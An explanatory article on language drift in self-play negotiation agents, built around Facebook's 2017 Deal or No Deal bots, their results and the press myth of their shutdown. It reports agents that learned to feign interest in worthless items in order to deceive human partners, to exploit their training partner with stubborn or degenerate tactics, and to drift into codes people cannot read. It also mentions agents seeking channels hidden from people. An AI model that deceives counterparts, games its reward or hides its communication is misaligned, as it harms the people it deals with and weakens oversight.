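# Language drift when negotiation agents train by self-play

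## What are negotiation self-play and language drift?

In negotiation self-play, a software agent learns to bargain by practising against copies or earlier versions of itself, and training makes the behaviour that brought it good deals more likely. Language drift is a common side effect. As the agent trains for reward, its messages move away from human usage in their form, meaning or role in the conversation. Researchers at Facebook observed this in 2017 with small neural networks that bargained over books, hats and balls. It is still a concern for the large language models that now negotiate prices and contracts.

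The case for self-play starts from a shortage of public negotiation transcripts. In *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) listed fifteen collections of negotiation dialogues. The largest held 6,682 conversations, and more than half held 500 or fewer. Most came from crowd workers playing assigned parts, and the survey's first version (2022) warned that such role-play may not reflect real bargaining in business or politics. Records that contain only offers are far more plentiful, but they don't show how people argue for a price. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) point to research on more than 25 million eBay negotiations.

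Self-play removes the shortage of practice material. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Yu and colleagues had one language model play both sides of several games, including a simple negotiation game, so they could generate as much material as their computers allowed. But nothing requires the copies to talk like people, and two agents that have settled on a private shorthand can earn the same reward as two that write good English.

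### The Deal or No Deal game

Much of the research uses one game, which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deal or No Deal?* Two players see the same pool of five to seven objects, made up of books, hats and balls. Each player sees a private list of what each kind of object is worth to them. The whole pool is worth 10 points to either player, but the lists differ. Every object has some value to at least one player, and some objects have value to both, so the two players can never both score 10.

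The players then chat freely, in turns, until one of them signals that they have a deal. Each player then separately states who gets what. If the two statements match, each player scores the value of the objects they receive; otherwise, both score zero. After ten turns, the players may give up, in which case both score zero.

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) calls the game semi-competitive because the sides want different things but both lose if they fail to agree. The game also tests communication, since the players state the deal separately. A player who has misunderstood the deal will probably state the wrong split, and then even a very good bargain scores nothing. The score does not depend on whether an outsider could have followed the conversation.

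For example, an agent and a person might negotiate over one book, one hat and three balls, with values from a dialogue that Lewis and colleagues printed. The agent values the book at 6, the hat at 4 and each ball at 0. The person values the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2.

| Agent gets | Person gets | Agent's score | Person's score | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book and hat | Three balls | 6 + 4 = 10 | 3 × 2 = 6 | Yes |
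| Book | Hat and three balls | 6 | 1 + 6 = 7 | Yes |
| Hat and three balls | Book | 4 + 0 = 4 | 3 | No |

A deal is Pareto-optimal if no other split would improve one side's score without lowering the other's. The split in the bottom row is not Pareto-optimal. Giving the balls to the person would raise their score from 3 to 9 and leave the agent's unchanged, and the split in the top row would be better for both. The person proposed the bottom-row split at one point in the printed dialogue, asking for the book and offering everything else. They could not see that the balls were worthless to the agent.

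There are sixteen ways to divide this pool, and only the four that give all three balls to the person are Pareto-optimal. One of the four gives the person everything, for scores of 0 and 10, so a Pareto-optimal deal wastes nothing but can be unfair. People find the game moderately hard. Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues from paid crowd workers. The players reached a deal in 80.1 percent of them, and 76.9 percent of those deals were Pareto-optimal.

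### From imitation to self-play

Training usually begins with imitation. Lewis and colleagues turned each human dialogue into two examples, one from each player's side. Each example listed the objects and their values to that player, followed by the conversation, with the writer of each turn marked, and then the final split. A neural network processed the conversation from left to right, assigning a probability to every possible next word. Training adjusted the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the word the person had written more probable.

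The result is a supervised model that writes fluent messages because it imitates human ones, but its training does not reward scoring points. Lewis and colleagues found that their model was too willing to compromise. Their explanation is that there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make another one, so acceptance is often the more probable reply even when a counter-offer would earn more points.

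Reinforcement learning brings the points in. The agent plays a whole negotiation, drawing each word at random according to its own probabilities, and collects its score at the end. Lewis and colleagues compared that score with the running average from earlier games. An above-average result made the words the agent had written more probable in similar situations; a below-average result made them less probable. In outline, the word at position $t$ of a dialogue of length $T$ got the weight

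$$\gamma^{T-t}(r-\mu)$$

where $r$ is the agent's score, $\mu$ is the running average and $\gamma$, which they set at 0.95, gives later words more influence. Suppose the agent averages 6 points and has just scored 10. A word at the very end gets a weight of 4, and a word ten places earlier gets about 2.4. The clever offer and the clumsy phrase beside it both gain, because a single score for the whole dialogue carries no information about which words earned it.

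Training a negotiation agent takes thousands of games, and each game needs an opponent. In self-play, identical copies of the model play each other, and their games become the new training data.

Much depends on whether the partner also learns. In joint training, both sides change as they play. Liu and colleagues' system is an extreme case because one set of parameters plays both roles under different instructions, so any improvement in one role immediately strengthens the opponent and keeps the practice challenging. But a partner that learns can also adapt to the agent's odd usage. If the agent begins to write "hat" when it wants the balls, the partner can learn the new meaning, and both will keep scoring points.

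With a fixed partner, only the agent's parameters change. Lewis and colleagues used their supervised model as the fixed partner after they found that updating both agents made their language diverge from human language. A fixed partner that learned English from people keeps interpreting "hat" as a hat, so the agent gains no reward from using a private code. But the partner's weaknesses don't change either, and an agent can find them with enough practice games. Researchers still disagree about which risk is worse. Liu and colleagues argue for a partner that keeps improving, because training against a fixed one leads the agent to exploit static strategies. Bergemann and colleagues chose a fixed opponent to stop the two sides from adapting to each other.

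Strictly speaking, training against a fixed partner counts as self-play only if the partner is an earlier version of the agent, as it was in the Facebook experiments. Bergemann and colleagues instead had their agents practise against a leading commercial model. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers against frozen buyer models from a different company, with no human dialogues to imitate. This training is one-sided, but the agent can exploit its partner in the same way.

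Self-play became known for its success in Go, chess and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In certain games of this type, self-play is theoretically guaranteed to be able to reach optimal play, given a large enough model and enough computing power. Liao and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not hold when success depends on collaborating with people. It also does not cover Deal or No Deal. In the table above, the combined score is 16, 13 or 7 depending on the split, so the players can win or lose together, and an agent that does well with its own copy may still fail to reach agreement with a stranger.

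### Three kinds of drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) divides language drift into structural, semantic and pragmatic drift, which correspond to form, meaning and use. Its agents played a game in which a speaker describes one of two images and a listener has to pick it out, but the categories also apply fairly well to bargaining. The negotiation lines below are invented.

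**Structural drift** occurs when messages stop being grammatical. A bargaining agent might write, "book book i the hat hat want book." In the picture game, one speaker that had first learned to write ordinary captions ended up producing repetitive strings such as "camping camping." This is the easiest kind of drift to catch, since a language model trained on normal text will give such strings a very low probability.

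**Semantic drift** is a change in what ordinary words mean. If both agents start using "hat" for the three balls, "I'll take the hat and you can have the rest" is still correct English, but a person who accepts the offer has agreed to a different deal from the one the agent will state. In the picture game, one speaker used "tree" for the ground.

A fluency check will miss drift that changes what messages mean but leaves them in good English. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) gives the example of a message that should convey two elephants and one lion. An agent with no constraint on its language might send "floopy globber", while one that only has to sound English might send a remark about democracy being a political system. Both messages would work as code if the receiver had learned them, but they would be useless to a person. To catch the remark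 about democracy, a tester has to compare the message with what it is supposed to describe.

**Pragmatic drift** occurs when a sentence is fluent and its words keep their normal meanings, but agents use it for an abnormal purpose in the conversation. For example, two agents might use "That's a nice hat" to close a deal on the last offer. A person would take it for small talk and either keep bargaining or state a different split at the end, and both sides would score zero.

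The picture game has only one message per round, so Lazaridou and colleagues define pragmatic drift more broadly, as a gap between how a person interprets a message and how the speaker assumes it will be interpreted. In their example, the message was "Mike has a hat", but Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess which one was meant. The listener that had trained with the speaker picked the right picture, presumably because the two shared a private understanding of what else the sentence conveyed.

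Lazaridou and colleagues also produced pragmatic drift on its own. They restricted a speaker to captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was real English and true. When training changed only the component that chose among the captions, the agent listener succeeded 88 percent of the time and human listeners 92 percent. When training also changed how both agents processed images, the agent listener rose to 96 percent and human listeners fell to 88. The four-point drop is modest, and the task was not a negotiation, but the result should worry anyone who trains bargaining agents because the training score rose while human understanding fell. Lazaridou and colleagues call pragmatic drift the most severe kind. It is also the hardest to detect automatically, because detecting it requires knowing how a person would interpret the message.

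More recent work also applies the term to a single model with no partner at all. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study the reasoning that language models write out before they answer, and define drift as a distance:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\left(P^{(HL)}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $P^{(HL)}$ gives the probabilities of what people would write in response, and $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows without limit as they become more different. Nobody can compute $P^{(HL)}$ exactly, so researchers use proxies.

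The definition is precise but too broad for negotiation. An agent that bargains harder than most people will make different offers and refuse more often, and this alone moves its messages away from the human average, even if they are all clear. Lewis and colleagues likewise cautioned that a divergence on their own measure of human-likeness may reflect different decisions about what to say, and not necessarily worse language.

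### Bad tactics in good English

Some of the worst behaviour this training produces is in English that is easy to read. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, trained agents for Deal or No Deal against a fixed model that imitated human players. Several of the agents learned to pick an offer and then keep repeating one sentence, such as "i need the ball." Apart from its capitalisation, the sentence is correct English, "ball" has its usual meaning, and anyone would recognise the sentence as a demand.

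Refusing to compromise is a degenerate tactic, meaning behaviour that scores well against the training partner but is useless or harmful against others. The fixed partner often gave in after the agent insisted for a few turns. People got annoyed when the other side wouldn't compromise, and many of those negotiations ended without a deal.

The distinction matters because the two faults need different remedies. A check on grammar and word meaning won't catch an agent that keeps repeating "I need the ball", because each repetition is good English. A drifted message may contain a generous offer that a person would have accepted had they understood it. One way to tell the faults apart is to ask a human partner what the agent was offering. The language has drifted if the partner can't say or gets it wrong, but if they understand the offer and are fed up with hearing it, the problem is the tactic.

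Some real transcripts are harder to classify. In work by He and colleagues, some agents were also rewarded for keeping a conversation going, and one that played a buyer kept telling the seller "it's in good condition condition". The grammar is broken, the remark makes little sense from a buyer, and the repetition earned reward. Sullivan and Koller accept that mindless repetition is drift in the narrowest sense, but leave it out of their analysis because it looks more like exploiting a flaw in the reward. Some of the Facebook agents opened a message with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. This is pragmatic drift, since "Deal" no longer closes the negotiation, but it may well be a tactic too. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned from the human dialogues that a message starting with agreement rarely leads to further bargaining.

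## What did Facebook's negotiation bots do in 2017?

In June 2017, researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory published a set of agents that bargained in readable English. The agent that pursued reward hardest won easily against a software opponent, but human players walked away from it so often that it earned no more from them than an agent that only imitated human players. Newspapers that summer instead reported that Facebook had shut down two bots because they had invented a secret language. Unreadable exchanges did occur, but in other experiments, not among the agents in the published results.

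### Imitation, reward and planning

Lewis and colleagues bought their 5,808 human dialogues on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They paid 15 cents per dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. The dialogues average 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each. They set aside 526 dialogues for testing, covering 252 combinations of objects and values that do not appear in the training data.

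Their supervised model is a recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time and after each word updates a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. One component encodes the player's goals, meaning the number of books, hats and balls and the value of each. A second reads the conversation and predicts the next word, and two more read the finished dialogue, one forwards and one backwards, to work out the final split. The model learned all its English from these dialogues, with no earlier training on other text. It learned to predict its partner's words as well as its own, so it could also simulate the partner.

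To train for reward, Lewis and colleagues started from the supervised model and ran 4,086 simulated conversations.

They also added a planning method, which they called dialogue rollouts. It changes none of the network's parameters and operates only when the agent has to choose a message. The agent draws ten candidate messages from its own probabilities. For each one it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides' lines, and predicts the final split. The value of a candidate $u$ is the average

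$$R(u)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} r(o_s)\,p(o_s\mid x_s)$$

where $x_s$ is one simulated conversation, $o_s$ is the split the network predicts from it, $r(o_s)$ is the agent's score for that split, and $p(o_s\mid x_s)$ is the probability the network gives it. The last factor marks down conversations that leave the deal unclear, because both players score zero if their final statements differ. The agent sends the candidate with the highest value.

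Suppose an agent values a book at 6 points, a hat at 4 and balls at 0, and its partner has offered it the hat and the balls. The probabilities in this example are invented. If the agent accepts, all five simulations end in that 4-point split, each with probability 0.95, so accepting has a value of 4 × 0.95 = 3.8. If it asks for the book and the hat instead, three simulations end with 10 points, each with probability 0.8, and two end with 4 points, each with probability 0.9. The counter-offer has a value of (3 × 8 + 2 × 3.6) / 5, or about 6.2, so the agent makes the counter-offer.

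The calculation's reliability depends on how accurately the partner is simulated. As Lewis and colleagues describe it, the network always predicts a complete division of the objects. The calculation can therefore account only indirectly for a partner who gets fed up and leaves, by assigning a lower probability to the predicted split.

### How the published agents stayed readable

Much of the later confusion comes from treating joint training and training against a fixed partner as the same thing. The drift appeared in joint training. Facebook's announcement of 14 June 2017 described it as the agents developing "their own language for negotiating". The researchers trained the published agents against the fixed supervised model instead.

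To limit drift, the researchers also made one supervised update on a batch of sixteen human examples after every four reinforcement learning updates. This pulled the agent back towards what people had written. The learning rate, which scales the size of each adjustment, was five times higher for the supervised updates, so the pull was probably stronger than the four-to-one ratio suggests.

Lewis and colleagues measured the remaining drift with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text that people wrote. For $N$ human-written words,

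$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i)\right)$$

where $p(w_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the word the person actually used, given the goals and the conversation so far. A model that gave every such word a probability of one in five would have a perplexity of 5, and lower is better. On the test dialogues, the supervised model had a perplexity of 5.47 and the reinforcement learning agent 5.86. In other words, the typical probability of the human's next word fell from about 18 percent to about 17 percent.

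That is a small change, but perplexity measures how well the agent predicts human messages, not how well it writes its own. An agent could predict people's words quite well and still make the same demand four turns in a row.

The researchers also had each agent rank the 2,083 different human messages in the test set, and recorded the position of the message a person had actually sent. Its average position was 522 for the supervised model and 518 after reinforcement learning, so the training caused no drift on this measure. The average was 844 with rollouts and 860 with both methods, so planning moved the agents' choices much further from human ones than training did. Lewis and colleagues cautioned that this doesn't necessarily mean the agents' English was worse.

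The human tests are further evidence that the language held up. Lewis and colleagues told participants that they were playing against other people, and few appeared to realise otherwise. However, the researchers published no perplexity for the runs in which both agents learned. The fixed partner and the supervised updates were together enough to maintain the language in this small game, but the researchers did not test them separately, so the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

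### Strong against software, weaker against people

Lewis and colleagues made four agents by using each of the two kinds of training with and without rollouts. They tested each agent on the held-out scenarios, against the supervised model and against Mechanical Turk workers. Each pair of scores in the table gives the agent's average first and its partner's second. The averages count a failed negotiation as zero, except in the column for agreed deals.

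| Agent | Score against supervised model | Agreement rate | Score against people | Agreement rate | Score against people, agreed deals only | Pareto-optimal share of deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 to 7.6 | 66.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 to 7.5 | 69.1% |
| Supervised with rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 to 7.4 | 78.3% |
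| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 to 7.1 | 82.4% |

Reinforcement learning and rollouts each improved results against the supervised model, and combining them worked best. The agent that used both scored 8.3 to the supervised model's 4.2 and reached a deal 94.4 percent of the time. It had also trained against this model, so whatever it had learned about the model's habits helped its score.

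With people, agreement moved the other way. The supervised model reached a deal in 76.5 percent of its games and the most heavily optimised agent in only 57.2 percent. That agent did get better deals, averaging 8.0 points when it reached one, against 6.2 for the supervised model. But its average over all games is its average per deal multiplied by its agreement rate:

$$0.572\times 8.0\approx 4.6 \qquad\qquad 0.765\times 6.2\approx 4.7$$

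The failed negotiations cancelled the whole gain. At 8.0 points per deal, the agent would have needed to reach a deal in about 59 percent of negotiations to match the score of an agent trained only by imitation.

Even the agent's advantage within agreed deals may be overstated. The people who stayed to the end may have been more patient, or may have had values that fitted the agent's demands. If so, the deals the agent lost were the harder ones, and the supervised model's average of 6.2 includes more of those.

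In their introduction, Lewis and colleagues wrote that they had shown for the first time that agents trained with reinforcement learning outperform their supervised counterparts in negotiations with humans. Their table supports this only if games that ended without a deal are left out. When those games count as zero, as the rules require, the reinforcement learning agent scored 4.3 on its own and 4.6 with rollouts, against 4.7 for the supervised model.

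The most optimised agent outscored its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2, whereas the supervised model lost to its partners, 4.7 to 5.8. This is a weak defence of the optimised agent, because the game rewards players for their own points, not their margin over the other side. The agent took the lead because its partners earned 1.6 points less than the supervised model's partners did, while its own score barely changed. The two sides' combined average was 10.5 points per game with the supervised model and 8.8 with the optimised one.

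Planning with rollouts alone did beat imitation, scoring 5.2 against people, the best result of the four models. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the score to 4.6. So Lewis and colleagues' broader claim that goal-based reasoning outperformed imitation with people is true of planning but not of training for reward. They did not report how many games people played against each agent, so the gap between 4.6 and imitation's 4.7 could easily be chance. The fall in agreement is much larger, and they reported significantly more failures to agree.

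Facebook's announcement said its best agent had "matched" human negotiators because it got better deals about as often as worse ones. That may be a fair comparison between the agent and its opponent in each game. However, pairs of humans averaged 6.0 points and reached a deal 80.1 percent of the time, and none of the four agents came close to that average when negotiating with people. About 43 percent of the best agent's games with people ended without a deal, although the company wrote that, while people sometimes walk away, its model "negotiates until it achieves a successful outcome".

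When the most optimised agent reached a deal with a person, the deal was Pareto-optimal 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 76.9 percent for pairs of humans. But the agent reached deals less often, so only about 47 percent of all its games with people ended in a Pareto-optimal deal, compared with about 62 percent of games between humans.

### Stubbornness and feigned interest

Lewis and colleagues attributed most of the failures to aggressive tactics. Conversations between people and the most optimised agent lasted 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3 for the supervised model, because the agent accepted offers less readily. It also tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The supervised model tended to give in, but people often preferred to take zero points rather than give in to an opponent who would not compromise. Neither the training partner nor the simulated partner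 in the rollouts reflected this preference well.

Holding out could lead to a better deal for both sides. In the printed dialogue over one book, one hat and three balls, the agent asked for the book and the hat, and repeated the demand after the person proposed taking only the book. The person then asked whether they would get all the balls, the agent agreed, and both scored more than they would have under the person's proposal. In another dialogue, the agent first asked for all the books and hats, but gave way and let the person have all three books. The agent scored 7 and the person scored 6.

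A less useful habit was opening a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then making a different offer. Lewis and colleagues list it as a common error of the most optimised agent and report that it frustrated human partners. Rollouts would tend to encourage it, because a simulator trained on the human dialogues will often predict that the conversation is about to end after such an opening, whatever offer follows.

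The researchers also found many cases in which an agent showed interest in something worthless to it and later gave it up as if making a concession. Their example has four books, two hats and one ball. The agent values each hat at 5 and everything else at 0. The person values each book at 1, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2.

The agent first offered the person the ball and asked for everything else, which would have given the agent 10 points and the person 2. The person refused. The agent then said that it needed the hats and that the person could have the rest. The person accepted and received the ball and four books, worth 6 points to them. The agent still got 10 points, because the books were worth nothing to it.

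From cases like this, Lewis and colleagues concluded that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. They noted that deceit is a complex skill that requires guessing what the other side believes, but the agent's method doesn't need such a guess. If the simulated partner often rejects an opening demand and then accepts a milder one, a large first demand will score well in the rollouts, however much the books are worth to the agent. The paper doesn't report how often the agents used the tactic, or how often the supervised model or the human players did. Facebook's announcement said people regularly use this tactic. If so, the agents may have learned some of it by imitation.

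The tactic, whatever the right word for it, misleads the partner in clear English, and in this example it worked on a person. The news site Quartz was one of the few outlets to suggest that a bot that had learned to lie in English was more worrying than one that talked nonsense.

### The "balls have zero to me" exchange

Adrienne LaFrance, a journalist at *The Atlantic*, published the famous transcript on 20 June 2017 in an article also available as Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). The transcript does not appear in the paper. It consists of twelve messages between two agents labelled Bob and Alice. Bob opens with "i can i i everything else" and a long row of full stops. Alice answers "balls have zero to me to me to me" and repeats "to me" several more times. They then exchange similar messages, with Bob varying the number of times he writes "i" and Alice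 switching between "zero", "0" and "a ball".

Several people have tried to decode the bots' language. Dhruv Batra, one of the Facebook researchers, suggested in July 2017 that repetition might stand for quantity, so saying "the" five times could mean wanting five copies of an object. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translated one of Bob's lines in full to mean that he would take three objects and Alice could have everything else. Quartz guessed that a run of "i"s might mean "want" or the name of an object. These readings don't agree, and none came with a test, such as changing the number of repetitions and checking whether the split changed.

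A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like this sometimes ended in a successful deal. This is weak evidence that the agents had a working code, because a deal requires only that their two final statements match. Two agents with the same training could sometimes match by habit without having told each other much.

The transcript gives little support to the several reports that explained the shorthand as more efficient than English. Alice's lines run to about twenty words, while people in the same game averaged under eight per turn. The published game also scores agents on the objects they receive, not on how briefly they talk. Some of the repetition may just be what a poorly constrained network produces. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), found it strikingly similar to Google Translate's output when people fed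 it meaningless text. He was willing to call the exchange a language in the loose sense of "machine language", but doubted that it had the word and sentence structure of a human language.

The spokesperson also told LaFrance that after the researchers adjusted their model, the bots sometimes developed bad bargaining strategies even though people could still follow the conversation. A magazine had thus reported both the unreadable messages and the bad strategies within a week of the announcement, but few later stories mentioned the strategies.

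### How a design choice became a shutdown

The first coverage expressed curiosity rather than fear. *The Atlantic* presented the drift as a glimpse of the future of language, based on what its writer LaFrance called "a buried line" in Facebook's report. Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) relayed the story to poetry readers as a promising development.

*How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own Language Unfolded* (Sneha, 2017), written for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, traced how the story changed in July. On 14 July, an article in the design magazine *Co.Design* asked whether people should stop AI from inventing languages they can't understand. It attributed the drift to a programming mistake and quoted Batra: "There was no reward to sticking to English language." Slashdot's summary, *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That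 Humans Can't Understand*, repeated the magazine's line that the researchers noticed the new language and "Then they stopped it". The day after the article, Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was a threat to the existence of civilisation, and by 25 July he and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, were arguing about it in public.

At the end of the month, news outlets merged the story of the bots with the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg. Most Indian outlets relied on the news agency IANS, which cited the website Tech Times. Tech Times had linked to Inquisitr, a site that took the bots' dialogue from *Co.Design* and presented it alongside the killer machines of the *Terminator* films. IANS reported that the incident happened a few days after the quarrel, although Facebook had already described the problem and its remedy on 14 June.

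The headlines became more alarmist as the story spread. The *Telegraph* wrote that Facebook "shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and the technology site BGR reported that engineers had panicked and shut the bots down. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017), the *Sun* asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". Gizmodo noted that one British tabloid quoted a robotics professor warning that similar technology "could be lethal" in military robots.

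The researchers did stop some early experiments. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that these experiments had rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal, and that after thousands of conversations the agents were using words in ways that people wouldn't. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it ended those experiments and changed the training. "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," Lewis said. In a post on 31 July, Batra objected that the press had confused changing the parameters of an experiment with unplugging an AI.

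Other accounts support them. *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* (Rash, 2017) reports that a Facebook spokesperson gave much the same reason, that the private language was not what the researchers had set out to study. The system was an experiment, not a product. Mark Wilson, who wrote the *Co.Design* article, told BOOM that he also understood the bots to have been reprogrammed, though he supposed this probably meant briefly switching them off. The dates also suggest that Facebook did not panic, since it had published working, English-speaking successors more than six weeks before the alarming headlines.

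Some of the corrections introduced new errors. The Register wrote that the researchers had found and fixed a software bug, but the program had done what it was rewarded for. Lewis was also slightly imprecise when he told Snopes that later experiments used established techniques to reward the agents for correct English. In the published method, the reward was still the negotiation score alone, and the supervised updates and the fixed partner pushed the agents towards English.

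The Independent kept "shut down" in the headline of its 2017 article, *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking*, but added a note that Facebook abandoned the experiment because the programs were not doing the work required, not out of fear.

The story came up again in early 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI systems, appeared to ask for private channels where people could not read their messages. Batra told Kahn that it felt like watching the same film again. Kahn noted that the cause was probably different, because the Moltbook agents were language models that had already been trained and did not learn from their exchanges, while the Facebook bots had drifted during training for reward. Batra added that the newer models had no doubt been trained on press coverage of his 2017 experiment.

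## Why does training for reward pull agents away from human language?

Deal or No Deal rewards agents for how they split the items, not for how they word their messages. English is therefore only one of several conventions that would let them coordinate equally well. Two agents that learn together can abandon it without losing points, as long as they both end up using the same new code.

Agents can drift away from human language gradually. A good score reinforces every word an agent used, even an odd phrase that didn't help. If the partner is also learning, it learns a little from each such game about what the phrase tends to mean. The phrase then hurts the score less the next time, so the agent uses it more often and the partner gets more practice with it.

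### A toy model of two learners

Suppose a speaker has to convey an offer. It uses an odd phrase with probability $p$ and ordinary English the rest of the time. The listener understands English with probability $a$ and the odd phrase with probability $q$. An understood message is worth 1 point, and the odd phrase has some small advantage worth $c$ whenever the speaker uses it. The expected payoff is

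$$(1-p)a+p(q+c)$$

and its slope in $p$ is $q+c-a$. Let $a$ be 0.9 and $c$ be 0.05. A fixed listener that understands the phrase 30 percent of the time gives a slope of 0.3 + 0.05 − 0.9 = −0.55, so training sends the speaker back to English. If the listener learns and $q$ passes 0.85, the slope turns positive and training rewards drift.

It may seem that $q$ could never get that high, because the speaker is giving up the phrase while the listener is still learning it. The outcome depends on who changes faster. Suppose the listener follows the slope of the same payoff, which in $q$ is simply $p$, and learns $k$ times as fast as the speaker. Then

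$$\frac{dp}{dt}=q-0.85 \qquad\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=kp$$

and the quantity $\sqrt{k}\,p+q-0.85$ moves away from zero in whichever direction it starts. If it starts above zero, the pair ends up in the odd code. Take a speaker that begins by using the phrase 20 percent of the time with a listener that understands it 30 percent of the time. At equal speeds, 0.2 + 0.3 is less than 0.85 and English survives. If the listener learns nine times as fast, 3 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9 and the pair drifts, even though the phrase loses points at first.

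The advantage $c$ need not come from brevity. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review of agents that invent their own codes, reports that senders tend to use the maximum message length because receivers can tell longer messages apart more easily. Repetition may therefore have helped the Facebook bots, although nobody has shown that it did. If $c$ is zero and the listener understands both forms equally well, the reward favors neither form, so the pair can drift away from English by chance.

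Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, proved a related result for a game with two messages. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and an executor then pushes a button. Red is right for the triangle and blue for the square. The reward depends on the shape and the button, so a pair that reverses both meanings scores as well as a pair that keeps them. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor sends the correct English message, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor obeys its English meaning. If both learn from the shared reward, the executor ends up reversing the meanings whenever

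$$\theta_I+\theta_E<1$$

at the start. An executor that begins at 0.7 understands English fairly well. Paired with an instructor that begins at 0.2, it learns to push blue on hearing "push red" before the instructor has learned to speak properly, and the two finish with a perfect score.

This model predicts no drift, though, if both agents begin above one half. Agents that have learned English from people should usually meet that condition for common words, but real vocabularies run to thousands of words, and the agents may have only a weak grasp of the rarer ones or of the situation they have to describe. Jacob and colleagues also proved that the drift disappears when one executor serves two instructors that start out alike but need opposite buttons for the same shape. The instructors' initial habits pull the executor in opposite directions and cancel out, so it can't adapt to one partner's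 mistakes.

Experiments with Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game provide some support for using a fixed listener. The researchers retrained four speakers with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions. Human listeners' success rose from 69 to 75 percent with one speaker and from 81 to 86 percent with another, but barely changed with the third (86 to 87) and fell with the fourth (71 to 68). They had collected 400 human judgements for each jointly trained speaker, so the smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

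### French to German through English

The clearest measurements of drift come from a translation game in which Lee and colleagues had one agent translate a French sentence into English and a second agent translate that English into German. The first agent's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence. The second agent learned by imitation to produce the correct German from the first agent's messages, so it kept adapting to those messages even if they stopped being normal English.

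Both agents could already translate when the game began, because they had trained on TED talks. The game used photo captions that existed in all three languages, so the researchers could compare each English message with a human version that the agents hadn't seen in training. They scored both languages with BLEU, which counts how many short runs of words in a machine translation also occur in a human one. Scores range from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a closer match.

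| Training in the game | BLEU of the English messages | BLEU of the final German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second agent only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Same, plus image reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Same, plus language-model reward (Wikipedia) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Same, plus both rewards (Wikipedia) | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Same, plus language-model reward (captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
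| Same, plus both rewards (captions) | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Training both agents for German alone raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51 but lowered the English score from 27.18 to 12.38. Training only the second agent raised the German score to 22.37 without changing the English score, so about three quarters of the improvement did not require drift.

The drifted messages still carried information. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket, the first agent left out "man" and ended its message by repeating "table", yet its partner produced the German word for man. One model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human version had "child". Nothing in its training data linked the two words, so the agents must have learned this meaning during the game. The first agent also tended to repeat itself, and its messages grew so long that the researchers capped them at the length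 of the French sentence.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes the same slow loss of grammar and meaning, which begins as soon as agents start training to complete a task. The paper proposes a remedy in which agents repeatedly imitate copies of themselves.

Lee and colleagues tried two additions to the first agent's reward. With both in place, an English message $m$ earned

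$$R=\log p_B(\text{German}\mid m)+\beta_{LM}\log p_{LM}(m)+\beta_G\log p_G(\text{image}\mid m)$$

where $p_B$ is the second agent's probability for the correct German. The second term comes from a language model trained on ordinary English and is higher for fluent messages. The third comes from a model that matches captions to photographs, and is higher when the message fits the picture. The researchers chose the weights $\beta_{LM}$ and $\beta_G$ by trial.

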